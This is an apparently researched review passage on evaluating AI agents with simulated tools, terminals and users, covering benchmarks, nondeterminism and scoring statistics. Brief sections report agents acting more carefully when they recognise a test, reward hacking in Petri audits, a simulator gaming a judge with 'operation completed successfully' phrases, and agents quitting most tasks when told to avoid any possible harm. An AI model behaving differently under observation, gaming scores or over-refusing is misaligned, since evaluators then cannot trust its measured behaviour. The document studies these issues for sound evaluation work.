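*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report from the Qwen team at Alibaba, prints the instructions for a model that simulates a Linux terminal. They give the permitted keystrokes, the installed packages, the free disk space and eight sample turns. The last part sets up a rare situation in which the disk has only 2 GB free, so a large package must download normally and then fail to unpack for lack of space. If the agent later checks the disk, the temporary folder should be full. An evaluator can create this situation with one paragraph of text, but the simulating model has to keep its output consistent with the full disk for the rest of the episode.

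### A deleted file

Suppose a folder contains three files and the agent deletes one. The table compares a real file system with a model that is given only the starting state and the latest command.

| Agent's command | Real file system | Model without stored state or history |
|---|---|---|
| `ls` (list the files) | data.csv, notes.txt, report.txt | data.csv, notes.txt, report.txt |
| `rm report.txt` (delete) | No output | No output |
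| `ls` | data.csv, notes.txt | data.csv, notes.txt, report.txt |
| `cat report.txt` (show the contents) | Error: no such file | An invented report |

Each of the model's outputs looks normal, but they cannot all be true. The agent may delete the file again or tell the user that the deletion failed. If it reports that the file is gone, a judge reading the transcript could accuse it of lying.

A model that receives the whole history has enough information to respond correctly after the agent deletes a file. But the delete command prints nothing, so the model has to infer from the command itself that the file is gone. It may have to do so again fifty commands later, after the agent has moved and renamed other files.

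Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a similar example in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* to argue for a stored state. In their system, the model proposes an output and a list of changes, such as removing report.txt. A program tries the changes on a copy of the state and saves them only if they break no known rules. The model can then consult the saved state before writing the next output. Across nine environments, this design predicted real outputs better than ordinary prompting did, and the agent's actions more often remained valid when the researchers replayed them in the real environment.

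A stored state doesn't prevent every error. If the model never proposes removing the file, the check may find nothing wrong, and the file will remain in the state from then on. The state is also incomplete, because nobody has described every folder in advance. Long and colleagues treat a missing entry as unknown rather than absent, so the model may have to invent a folder's contents when the agent first opens it and keep them the same afterwards.

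### ToolEmu and risky behaviour

ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2023, was the first well-known test to look for risky behaviour using simulated tools. GPT-4 simulated 311 tools in 36 groups, including bank accounts, smart locks, patient records and traffic control. A mistake with the real tools could cost money or injure someone.

In the 144 cases that *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) describes, the user asks for something harmless but leaves out information the agent needs to do it safely. For example, the user asks the agent to give Alice Smith access for a delivery, and a careless agent may let in the wrong person. The model playing the tools is told what is missing and which actions would be risky, and it sets up the situation to make the agent more likely to fail. Separate evaluators then score the agent's safety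 and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

A simulated environment can produce failures that could not happen in the real world, so Ruan and colleagues had people check the failures that ToolEmu found. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, report that the reviewers accepted 68.8% of them as realistic risks. They call the other 31.2% a false positive rate, but it is a share of the reported failures, not of the safe episodes. The safest agent failed in 23.9% of cases. If the reviewers accepted the same share of its failures, about 16% of its cases contained a realistic failure. The check does not measure how many real risks the simulation missed.

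These figures make ToolEmu more useful for finding possible failures than for measuring how often they happen. It also took about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours for a real sandbox. Researchers can search widely with simulated tools and then reproduce the worst failures in a real but isolated system.

A good score also has to be interpreted in light of the hostile set-up, in which requests are designed to go wrong. Bonagiri and colleagues told 12 models to quit whenever they could not rule out harm or needed more information. Claude 4 Sonnet then quit 72% of the tasks, and its safety score rose from 1.0 to 2.2 with almost no loss of helpfulness. An agent that quit ordinary requests this often would be of little use, so an evaluator would also have to test the instruction on safe requests, with tools that behave normally, to find out whether it makes agents too cautious.

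### StableToolBench and services that stop working

Simulated tools can also replace harmless services that no longer work. ToolBench tests agents on a large collection of real online services. When Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tried those services for *StableToolBench*, only 44.4% of calls succeeded. Some services had disappeared and others refused access, so an agent could fail even if it made the right call.

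When an agent calls a tool, StableToolBench first looks for a recorded reply to the same call. If there is none, it tries the real service. If that fails, GPT-4 Turbo writes a reply, using the service's documentation and up to five recorded calls as examples. The system saves each new reply for reuse. When the researchers switched off half of the working services, the agents' scores barely changed, whereas similar failures had clearly lowered them in the original set-up.

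The researchers also showed three people pairs of real and simulated replies from 70 services. The reviewers could not distinguish them well and more often chose the simulated reply as the more realistic one. Guo and colleagues argue that simulated replies only need to be realistic, so a simulated weather service needs to give a reasonable temperature, not today's actual one. This is enough if the agent only has to fetch and report a number, but if the agent then asks for the same forecast in Fahrenheit, the two temperatures have to match.

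A later experiment by the same group suggests that a simulator needs to do more than give realistic-looking replies. In *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) ran agents on 158 tasks with three sources of replies: the real services, GPT-4o simulating them, and a small model trained to simulate them on about 95,000 calls and replies. The agents' scores with the trained model were close to those with the real services, but their scores with GPT-4o were much lower. A person reading one reply can judge whether it looks right, but probably not whether it contains what the agent needs for its next step.

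GPT-4o was particularly poor at answering faulty calls, such as those with a missing argument. Agents need good error messages to correct such calls. GPT-4o also judged how well replies followed the documentation and the request. On services that the small model had not seen in training, GPT-4o rated its own replies to faulty calls 2.1 out of 10 and the small model's 8.3.

Recorded replies can also reintroduce the problem of the deleted file. StableToolBench looks up a recording by the service, the function and its arguments, regardless of what the agent did earlier. This works for facts that don't change, but in a file system, if the agent ran `ls`, deleted report.txt and ran `ls` again, the second call would return the recording of the first, which still lists report.txt.

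### How accurately models predict an environment

In their survey, Li and colleagues found that models trained on records of an environment predict it much better than models that only receive instructions, and that accuracy on single steps doesn't guarantee a reliable episode.

*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of accuracy. It gave models a real history and an action, and counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the real result exactly. The table compares the best of seven general models, each given three examples, with Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model trained on the environment.

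| Environment | Best general model | Trained Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop (an online shop) | 66.1% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench (online services) | 0% | 48.9% |

Exact matching counts a correct free-text reply as wrong if it uses different words. For the online services, the researchers also measured how many words the two replies shared. The trained model scored 79 out of 100 on this measure, and none of the general models scored above 14.

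The survey describes predicted shop pages that closely resemble the real page but leave out the product the agent is supposed to buy. Such a page would score highly in a text comparison, but the agent could not complete its task.

To test whole episodes, the researchers let agents work in the simulated environment and then replayed the same actions in the real one. They divided the success rate on replay by the agents' success rate when working in the real environment from the start. With the trained Qwen model as the environment, this ratio averaged 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld, 0.92 in TextWorld and 0.67 in WebShop.

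A high ratio does not mean that the simulated score is right. These are the results of two agents in SciWorld:

| Agent | Success in the real environment | Success in the simulation | Success on replay | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.0% | 45.6% | 58.0% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 36.8% | 50.0% | 36.6% | 0.99 |

GPT-4 Turbo has an almost perfect ratio, but an evaluator who had only the simulation would have reported a success rate of 50% instead of 37%. They would also have ranked it above Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did far better in the real environment. At least 12% of Claude's episodes failed in the simulation although the same actions worked in the real environment. These errors occurred even though the model simulating the environment predicted 98.6% of single steps exactly. That model was trained on episodes played by GPT-4o, so it may have been less accurate for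 agents that act differently.

Those agents are old, but newer models still have difficulty simulating an environment. *Qwen-AgentWorld* includes a test with 2,170 outputs from real terminals, websites, phones and other systems. In the scoring, the contents of a file that the agent wrote must match exactly, but the version number of a preinstalled program only has to be plausible, and a process number only has to be valid. The best model, which the Qwen team trained for this purpose, scored 58.7 out of 100, and GPT-5.4 scored 58.3. These scores are average quality ratings, not percentages of correct outputs. The lowest ratings were for factual accuracy.

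Training a simulator on a judge's scores can introduce a different fault. The Qwen team's model learned to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully" to its outputs because they raised the judge's scores. The team changed the scoring to prevent this. In a test, such a phrase could lead an agent to treat a failed command as successful.

### Choosing between four kinds of environment

An evaluator can use the live service, write a program that copies it, replay recorded replies or have a model simulate it.

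| Environment | Coverage | State consistency | Cost | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live service | Everything the service offers while it works | Real, but updates and other users can change it | Access fees, test accounts and resetting after each episode | Mistakes have real effects |
| Coded copy | Only the functions someone has built | Exact if the code is right | High to build, low to run | Safe if isolated from real systems |
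| Recorded replies | Only calls that someone has recorded | Poor if the replies should depend on earlier actions | Low once recorded | Safe to replay |
| Simulated tool | Almost any call that text can describe | Unreliable without a stored state and checks | Low to build, but each reply needs a model | No real effects if every call stays simulated |

Li and colleagues recommend code when the rules are fixed and can be written down, and a language model when the replies depend on broad knowledge of the world. Many tools need both. In an email tool, a program can record which messages exist and which the agent has deleted, while a model writes a colleague's reply. The program would then keep deleted messages from reappearing, even if the model lost track of them.

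Coded copies are also becoming easier to build because language models can write them. The survey describes one project that produced 191 environments, in which one agent tried unusual cases and another inspected the resulting changes. Another project stored the state of more than 1,000 environments in databases. A mistake in such a program stays the same until someone corrects it, whereas a model that plays the tool can make a new one in every episode.

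Most evaluators have preferred code to language models for safety testing. Of the 40 agent-safety benchmarks that Li and colleagues reviewed, 34 used real or structured tools in an isolated setting, and only ToolEmu used a language model to simulate them. Simulating tools with a model remains attractive when a realistic copy would take too long to build or the real action cannot be undone.

### When the agent recognises the simulation

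If a deleted file reappears, an agent can infer that its computer is simulated. If it concludes that it is being tested, it may behave more carefully than it would in real use, and the measured risk will then be too low.

Realism is a particular concern for Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025 to look for behaviour such as deception. A model called the auditor plays the users and the tools in a conversation with the agent, and a judge then scores the transcript. Anthropic has used Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The auditor can stage many situations quickly, but it has to make up much of what the agent sees, and any of it may look artificial.

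Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make the tests more realistic, along with 70 new scenarios. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the documentation for a current version, describes a filter that scores the auditor's outputs for realism, with a default minimum score of 0.6. The filter is off unless the evaluator turns it on, so two audits with the same scenarios can differ in how artificial they look.

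Existing benchmarks don't clearly show how much realism changes an agent's behaviour. Li and colleagues report more unsafe behaviour in safety benchmarks with more realistic environments. But those benchmarks also differ in their tasks and scoring, either of which could explain the difference.

Researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program gave Petri's auditor the system prompts, tool definitions and code from real deployments instead of having it invent them. They measured realism by a win rate, the share of comparisons in which the audit looked more realistic than a transcript from real use, so 50% would mean the two were equally convincing. In tests for reward hacking, where an agent cheats to get a good score instead of doing the task, the real materials raised the win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of cheating did not change significantly.

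One explanation is that the agents' decisions to cheat did not depend on whether the test looked real. Another is that the test, despite its win rate of 32.8%, still contained enough clues for them to recognise it. The win rate can't show which is right, because it measures how a transcript compares with a real one, not what the agent believed. An agent has no real transcript to compare with, so it may miss clues that are obvious in a side-by-side comparison, or notice others that don't show up in one.

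## Repeating a test and getting the same result

People may mean different things when they call a test repeatable. A programmer tracing a strange failure wants every message to be the same as before. A researcher checking a published score needs only the same average, within the range that chance allows. Someone comparing an agent from 2030 with one from 2026 needs the test to still run. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, similarly distinguishes identical text from stable averages, and argues that "reproducible" is incomplete until authors say which they mean.

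A model's average score can stay stable across runs while many of its individual answers change. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked Llama-3-8B the same multiple-choice questions ten times at a high temperature. Its accuracy averaged 42.8%, with a standard deviation of only 0.6 points, but it gave the same answer in at least nine of the ten runs on just 11% of the questions. Agents can behave similarly. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), which tests agents that use scientific software, 59% of the questions switched between right and wrong across reruns, while the total score had a standard deviation of 5.5 points.

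| Environment | Identical replies to identical actions | Same average | Usable years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle function | Yes, with a recorded seed if it uses chance | Yes | Yes, if someone keeps the code and whatever it depends on |
| Recorded replies | Yes, but only for recorded actions | Only if agents rarely leave the recording | Yes |
| Hosted model | Not guaranteed | Usually, while the model stays the same | Only until the company withdraws it |
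| Open-weight model on one's own hardware | Possible with special software | Yes, with the same weights and software | Yes, if someone keeps both and can pay for the hardware |
| Live service | No | Only while the service and its data stay the same | Unlikely |

These entries describe only the environment. An oracle function returns the same reply to the same guess, but the agent may guess differently when the test is repeated, so the episode as a whole can change.

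A few programs also fail to repeat results exactly. *GPUSimBench* (2026) examined physics simulators that run on graphics chips, with fixed seeds and no deliberate randomness. In two of them, Isaac Lab and ManiSkill, copies of the same scene running side by side reached measurably different outcomes, although the overall distribution of outcomes stayed the same from run to run.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

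At temperature zero a language model always picks the highest-scoring token, so the same input should always produce the same text. In practice it often doesn't. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an account that the AI company published in September 2025, explains why:

1. Computers round the numbers they add, so the order of addition matters. Adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1.
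2. A server processes requests from many customers together in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is.
3. To use the chips efficiently, the software divides up its sums differently for small and large batches. The same prompt therefore gets slightly different scores for the next token.
4. When two tokens are nearly tied, the small difference can change which one wins. Everything the model writes afterwards follows from a different word.

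The company asked a large Qwen model to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the software to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate trial with a smaller model, the rewritten software took 42 seconds to process a set of requests that normally took 26.

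Changing the hardware has a similar effect. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) ran models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. For one small reasoning model, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of up to 9% with the usual 16-bit numbers. The variation almost disappeared with 32-bit numbers, which round less.

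A model can write different text and still get the same result. When Verma turned on a common speed-up that reuses earlier computations, the text changed for 34% to 47% of mathematics questions, depending on the model. Average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, although 1% to 2% of the answers went from right to wrong.

How much this variation affects an interactive test depends on what the environment is allowed to write. A model limited to answering "yes", "no" or "unknown" changes its reply only if two of those words are almost equally likely. A simulated user that writes whole sentences can diverge at any word, and the agent then reads a different message and may take a different next step.

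Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores still vary between runs when the environment is ordinary software. They ran agents on 500 programming tasks ten times in each set-up, for a total of 60,000 episodes, and used automated tests to decide success. Within a set-up, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero didn't help, and one agent built on Qwen3-32B still scored anywhere from 19.8% to 25.2%.

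Setting the temperature to zero can also change how well an agent performs. One coding agent's average score fell from 31.4% at its recommended temperature to 20.4% at zero. An evaluator who chose zero to make runs repeatable would have underestimated the agent as people use it, and the runs would still not have been identical.

### Why recorded conversations stop fitting

A recording always returns the same text, but that text fits only as long as the new agent's messages match the old agent's.

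In an example from Yao and colleagues, a τ-bench customer wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles. The agent looks up the booking, explains that this kind of ticket can't be changed, and offers to cancel it and book another. The customer tells it to just cancel. If this recorded reply is replayed to a new agent that begins by asking for the booking number, it doesn't answer the question. If the new agent instead says that the ticket can't be changed and wrongly offers no alternative, the recorded reply leaks a solution that the agent should have found and offered itself.

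Even the same agent, run again, soon departs from the recording of its earlier run. Bjarnason and colleagues compared repeated runs of one agent on one task and found that they often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. A different agent will probably diverge from the recording sooner.

Recordings remain useful for narrower jobs. Researchers can rescore them after correcting a judge, or give a new agent the conversation up to a certain point and examine only its next message. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) recommend snapshots, mock services and recorded tool outputs for replaying what an agent observed. They point out that a seed can't do this because web pages and database rows can still change.

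### Models that change or disappear

When a hosted model plays the environment, the company that runs it decides how long the test can be repeated with the same model. Yao and colleagues used gpt-4-0613, a version of GPT-4, to play the customers in τ-bench. OpenAI scheduled that version for shutdown on October 23, 2026, according to its *Deprecation notice*. The notice also lists GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote the simulated replies in StableToolBench. OpenAI says that after a shutdown, other programs can no longer reach the model through the standard API.

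The code, tasks and databases of τ-bench are still available, so researchers can run the benchmark with another model as the customer. The new scores may not be comparable with the old ones, because *Lost in Simulation* (2026) identifies sensitivity to the choice of user model as a problem in τ-bench.

Requests to retired models fail on Anthropic's own platforms, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, which at least alerts the evaluator. But Databricks' *retired models policy* describes a case in which calls continue to work. From November 19, 2026, Databricks automatically sends requests for Gemini 3.6 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A test that used the older model to play the customer would keep running with the newer one in that role, and the evaluator would not be able to tell from the scores.

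Using a dated version name, such as the gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 that Barres and colleagues used, guards against silent upgrades by the developer but not against withdrawal. The withdrawal date can also depend on which company supplies the model. T-Systems' *Scheduled for Retirement* lists November 30, 2026 as the date Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna leave that company's platform, and Anthropic notes that its own dates apply only to platforms it operates.

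### Keeping the weights

Zhou and colleagues chose Llama-3.1-405B for AR-Bench because nobody can withdraw a copy of a model that a laboratory has already downloaded. But at two bytes for each of its 405 billion parameters, the weights take up about 810 gigabytes, so running it requires at least 11 graphics cards with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A hosted model is far cheaper for a laboratory that runs a test twice a year. Using GPT-4 to play the customer cost Yao and colleagues $0.23 per shop task, and using GPT-4.1 later cost Barres and colleagues about $0.06.

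A smaller open model may be the better compromise. QwQ-32B was the more accurate of the two on the AR-Bench puzzle questions, and its weights, at roughly 65 gigabytes, fit on one such card.

A model's weights alone do not determine its replies. Verma cites a 2026 survey by Pape and colleagues in which one small reasoning model's accuracy varied by 16.6 percentage points across five inference engines, the programs that run a model's weights. Some of the gap came from different default settings, which researchers can correct, and some from numerical differences. Verma recommends that researchers who want an identical replay record the exact versions of the model and the engine, the prompt, the hardware, the number format, the state of any caches and how the server batched requests, though an exact match is still not certain.

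A preserved model also becomes less suitable as a simulator as agents improve. An agent from 2030 may write longer messages or propose solutions that a model from 2024 misunderstands, and those misunderstandings would lower the better agent's score. If the evaluator replaces the model, new scores are no longer comparable with old ones. To measure how much the scores change, the evaluator can run a swap test, in which the same agents attempt the same tasks once with the old model in the environment and once with the new one. This is possible only while the old model still works.

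### Where the variation in a score comes from

Suppose an evaluator has $M$ tasks and runs each $N$ times. The score is the share of successful episodes. How much would it change if someone repeated the whole exercise with new tasks of the same kind? Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, divide the variance into a part between tasks and a part within them. Splitting the second part between agent and environment gives

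$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_E^2}{MN}$$

Here $\sigma_T^2$ measures how much the agent's chance of success differs from task to task. $\sigma_E^2$ measures how much that chance shifts on a given task because the environment's replies vary, and $\sigma_A^2$ is the remaining variation, which comes from the agent's own random choices. With an exact oracle function, $\sigma_E^2$ is zero. Milletarì and Kundu combine $\sigma_E^2$ and $\sigma_A^2$, and ordinary reruns can't separate them because the environment's replies and the agent's choices both change at once.

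More runs per task shrink only the second fraction. For example, an agent that succeeds half the time might have $\sigma_T^2 = 0.10$ and $\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_E^2 = 0.15$. The standard error is the square root of the variance.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Episodes | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 7.1 |
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 5.2 |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 4.5 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 3.5 |

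With 50 tasks, the error can't fall below about 4.5 points, however many times the evaluator repeats each one. Spending 200 episodes on 200 different tasks gives a more precise score than running 50 tasks four times each. But if the claim concerns only those 50 tasks, variation between tasks no longer adds to the error, and running each task four times instead of once reduces it from 5.5 points to 2.7.

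A common mistake is to treat every run as a new task. In Milletarì and Kundu's simulation of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, this gave a standard error of 2.5 points instead of the correct 7.3.

A language model that scores the episodes adds its own variation. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images and tools, measured this by judging the same saved episodes three times. The standard deviation was 0.95 points for one agent and 0.79 for another. Complete reruns, with a new simulated user each time, gave standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70. Three repetitions are too few to measure a spread well, but much of the variation between reruns may have come from the judge rather than the conversations.

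These calculations don't account for a fixed bias. Suppose a simulated customer consistently reveals details too early, which raises an agent's score by four points. A hundred runs per task would give a very precise score that is still four points too high, and adding tasks with the same customer wouldn't correct it. The expected squared error of a score is its variance plus the square of its bias, and repetition reduces only the variance. To find the bias, researchers have to change the environment, for instance by replacing the simulated customer with people, as *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* does.

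### Succeeding every time

Companies often need to know whether an agent will handle the same request correctly every time. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for this purpose, the probability that all of $k$ independent runs of a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. If a task has $n$ runs and $c$ of them succeed, the estimate for that task is

$$\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominator is the number of ways to choose $k$ of the $n$ runs, and the numerator is the number of those choices in which every run succeeded. With six successes in eight runs and $k = 4$, the estimate is 15/70, or 21%. Raising the success rate to the fourth power instead gives $(6/8)^4 = 32\%$. Milletarì and Kundu show that this shortcut gives estimates that are too high on average. The formula also needs at least $k$ runs, so Barres and colleagues, who ran each task four times, can estimate pass^4 but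 not pass^8.

pass^8 also has to be computed for each task before averaging across tasks. If an agent always solves one task and never solves another, its average success rate and its pass^8 are both 50%, but averaging the two tasks first and then computing $0.5^8$ would give 0.4%. In the τ-bench shop tasks, an agent built on GPT-4o had a success rate of about 61% and a pass^8 of about 25%. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been about 2%.

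Pass^k measures reliability only if runs can vary. Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature to 0 and the customer's to 1, so that the customer would word the same request differently each time. Barres and colleagues set both to 0 to make the results more deterministic. If the results had been fully deterministic, every run of a task would have been the same and pass^k would have equalled pass^1 for any $k$. Evaluators who want to measure reliability should therefore let the customer's wording vary.

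But the simulated customer adds mistakes as well as variety. Barres and colleagues found that the simulated user made a critical error, which makes the task impossible, in 6% of telecom conversations. At that rate, an agent that never fails on its own would have a pass^1 of 94%. If the errors are independent and equally likely on every task, its pass^8 would be $0.94^8$, or about 61%. At the 13% rate found in the airline tasks, pass^1 would be 87% and pass^8 about 33%.

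Critical errors are probably more likely on some tasks than on others, because some instructions are longer or more confusing. In the table, the average error rate is always 6%, and only the spread of errors across tasks varies.

| Where the critical errors occur | pass^1 | pass^4 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% of conversations on every task | 94% | 78% | 61% |
| 12% of conversations on half of the tasks | 94% | 80% | 68% |
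| 60% of conversations on a tenth of the tasks | 94% | 90% | 90% |
| Every conversation on 6% of the tasks | 94% | 94% | 94% |

Scattered errors eventually cause almost every task to fail at least once, while errors that recur in the same few tasks leave the others unaffected. If runs are independent, the even spread in the first row gives the lowest possible pass^8 for a given average success rate.

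The 6% figure comes from three errors in 50 conversations, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 17%. If the errors are spread evenly, the perfect agent's pass^8 could be anywhere from about 24% to 90%. An agent that fails 6% of the time with a flawless customer could produce the same figures. Someone has to read the failed conversations to tell the two cases apart.

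## Do simulated users predict results with people?

In 2026, two groups had people play τ-bench's customers in place of a language model, to test whether the simulated customer biases an agent's score. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, compared 31 simulated users with 451 people. *Lost in Simulation*, by Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, compared one simulated user with people from four countries.

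### The same 165 tasks with people and with models

Zhou, Sun and colleagues used all 165 airline and shop tasks and kept GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout. They recruited US adults through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. Each participant read the instruction a language model would normally receive, typed the customer's messages and filled in a survey about the agent. Three separate groups each covered all the tasks, which gave 495 conversations. The 31 models then played the same customers.

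The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the episodes with people, give or take about four points for chance. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that simulated users, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones. Chance probably raised that figure a little, because it is the highest of many results, but chance alone cannot explain a difference of 14 points.

In one task, a customer called Daiki Johnson wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". The lookup failed, the participant tried a user name instead, and the conversation took eight customer turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote polite full sentences, confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in one message, and finished in three turns. The overall figures show similar differences:

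| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite word such as "please" or "thanks" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Zhou, Sun and colleagues conclude that simulated users create an "easy mode" because they give complete information early and cooperate when the agent makes mistakes. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary these habits separately, so it can't show which one helps the agent. Giving more information early is evidently not enough to make a simulated user easier than a person. UserLM-8B, a model trained to imitate users, averaged 4.8 identifiers, such as order numbers, per message, compared with 2.6 for people, but the agent did worse with it than with people.

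The researchers also filtered the human conversations, keeping only those in which GPT-5 judged that the participant had followed the instruction and answered the survey responsibly. On 51 conversations that one of the researchers had labelled, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 good ones and accepted 2 of the 11 bad ones. Participants who misread the task or gave up are therefore mostly missing. Including them would probably have lowered the success rate with people and increased the difference from the simulated users.

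### The User-Sim Index

To summarise how closely a simulated user resembles people, Zhou, Sun and colleagues combined six measures into a score from 0 to 100, the User-Sim Index. Four of them describe the customer's messages: their style, how they give information, how they ask for clarification, and how they react to errors. Each of these four is an average over several simple counts, such as the share of polite messages. If the count is $M$ for the model and $H$ for people, the score for it is

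$$\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H} \times 100$$

Two equal counts score 100. GPT-4o scores 48 for politeness, because 49.0% of its messages are polite compared with 15.3% of people's. It scores 7 for very short messages, which make up 1.0% of its messages and 29.0% of people's.

The fifth measure is the calibration gap, which Seshadri and colleagues had adapted from a standard test of whether a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. Researchers sort the tasks into levels of difficulty, compare the agent's success with simulated users and with people at each level, and average the differences:

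$$G = \sum_i w_i \left| s_i^{\text{people}} - s_i^{\text{simulated}} \right|$$

Here $s_i$ is the success rate at level $i$, in percent, and $w_i$ is that level's share of the tasks or episodes. The formula takes the absolute value of each difference so that an overestimate at one level can't cancel an underestimate at another.

The sixth measure, $E$, is 100 minus the average difference between the model's survey answers and people's, as a percentage of the scale. If $D_1$ to $D_4$ are the four measures of the messages, the index is

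$$\frac{D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + (100 - G) + E}{6}$$

The best simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Comparing the three groups of people with one another in the same way gave a score of 92.7. Stronger models were not reliably better at simulating users. Claude Opus 4, for instance, scored 59.2, while the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.0.

A high index does not mean that a simulated user predicts success well, as these results show:

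| Who plays the customer | User-Sim Index | Calibration gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.0 | 11.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.5 | 17.2 |
| GPT-4o | 71.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62.1 | 33.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.3 | 8.1 |
| Another group of people | 92.7 | 8.1 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote less like a person than almost any other model, yet its calibration gap was as small as the gap between two groups of people. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher on the index, but its calibration gap was four times as large. Because the index averages six numbers, even a gap of 34 points lowers it by less than six points. An evaluator who wants to know how often an agent will succeed should look at the calibration gap rather than the index.

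The 8.1-point gap between groups of people is a baseline for judging the other gaps, and it is roughly what chance alone would produce with 165 tasks spread over five levels. Each gap is at least as large as the difference in overall success, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o must have come within about ten points of the human success rate. The "easy mode" therefore describes many simulated users, but not all to the same degree.

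The counts are rough because, for example, the measure of reactions to errors searches every message for words such as "instead" without checking that the agent had just made a mistake. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether measures like these detect serious faults. They took real sessions in which people had worked with agents on apps, documents and designs, and had a model replay each user's part. They then introduced ten kinds of fault. For example, they told some simulated users to approve broken work, told others to favour one agent, and gave others a different goal from the real user's. The score on the behavioural part of the User-Sim Index did not reliably drop for any of the ten.

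That result is partly due to the design of the comparison. The index was built for customer service and entered the comparison as a single score, while the rival sets of measures could pass if any one of their several scores fell. The set that caught all ten faults was the researchers' own. Still, the index has a real weakness, because counts of polite words and short messages can't show that a customer has asked for the wrong thing. One planted fault, which cut conversations short, made the simulated users look more human on some of the researchers' own measures. The model's conversations normally ran longer than those of real users, so shortening them brought their length closer to the human average.

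### Satisfied customers and failed tasks

The survey asked participants whether the agent had completed their task, and their answers were only weakly related to τ-bench's scores. Participants said the agent succeeded in 70.6% of the episodes that failed the database check and received zero reward, and that it failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of the episodes that passed and received full reward.

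Yao and colleagues designed τ-bench on the premise that if the company's policy and the customer's wishes allow only one final database, comparing databases can replace "subjective and noisy human judgments". The survey doesn't refute this, because participants saw what the agent wrote but, unlike the program, did not compare the final database with the correct one. If the agent sends a refund to the wrong card and reports that the refund is done, the customer may be satisfied until they see their bank statement. An agent that breaks the policy in the customer's favour will also please the customer.

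An agent that correctly refuses a forbidden change gets full reward but may leave the customer dissatisfied. Of the episodes that participants marked as blocked by policy, 81% received full reward. Some zero rewards were probably wrong, because the tasks contained errors that later versions of the benchmark corrected.

The success rate was 63.6% over 495 episodes, so about 180 had zero reward. Participants called about 127 of those (70.6%) a success. Finding out how many of the 127 were scoring errors would require checking whether the agent in each one broke a rule, made a hidden mistake, or solved the problem in a valid way that the answer key didn't allow. Without that check, the 70.6% shows that the reward is a poor measure of customer satisfaction, but not that 70.6% of the zero rewards were wrong.

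### Changing the model that plays the customer

Seshadri and colleagues first kept GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 shop tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

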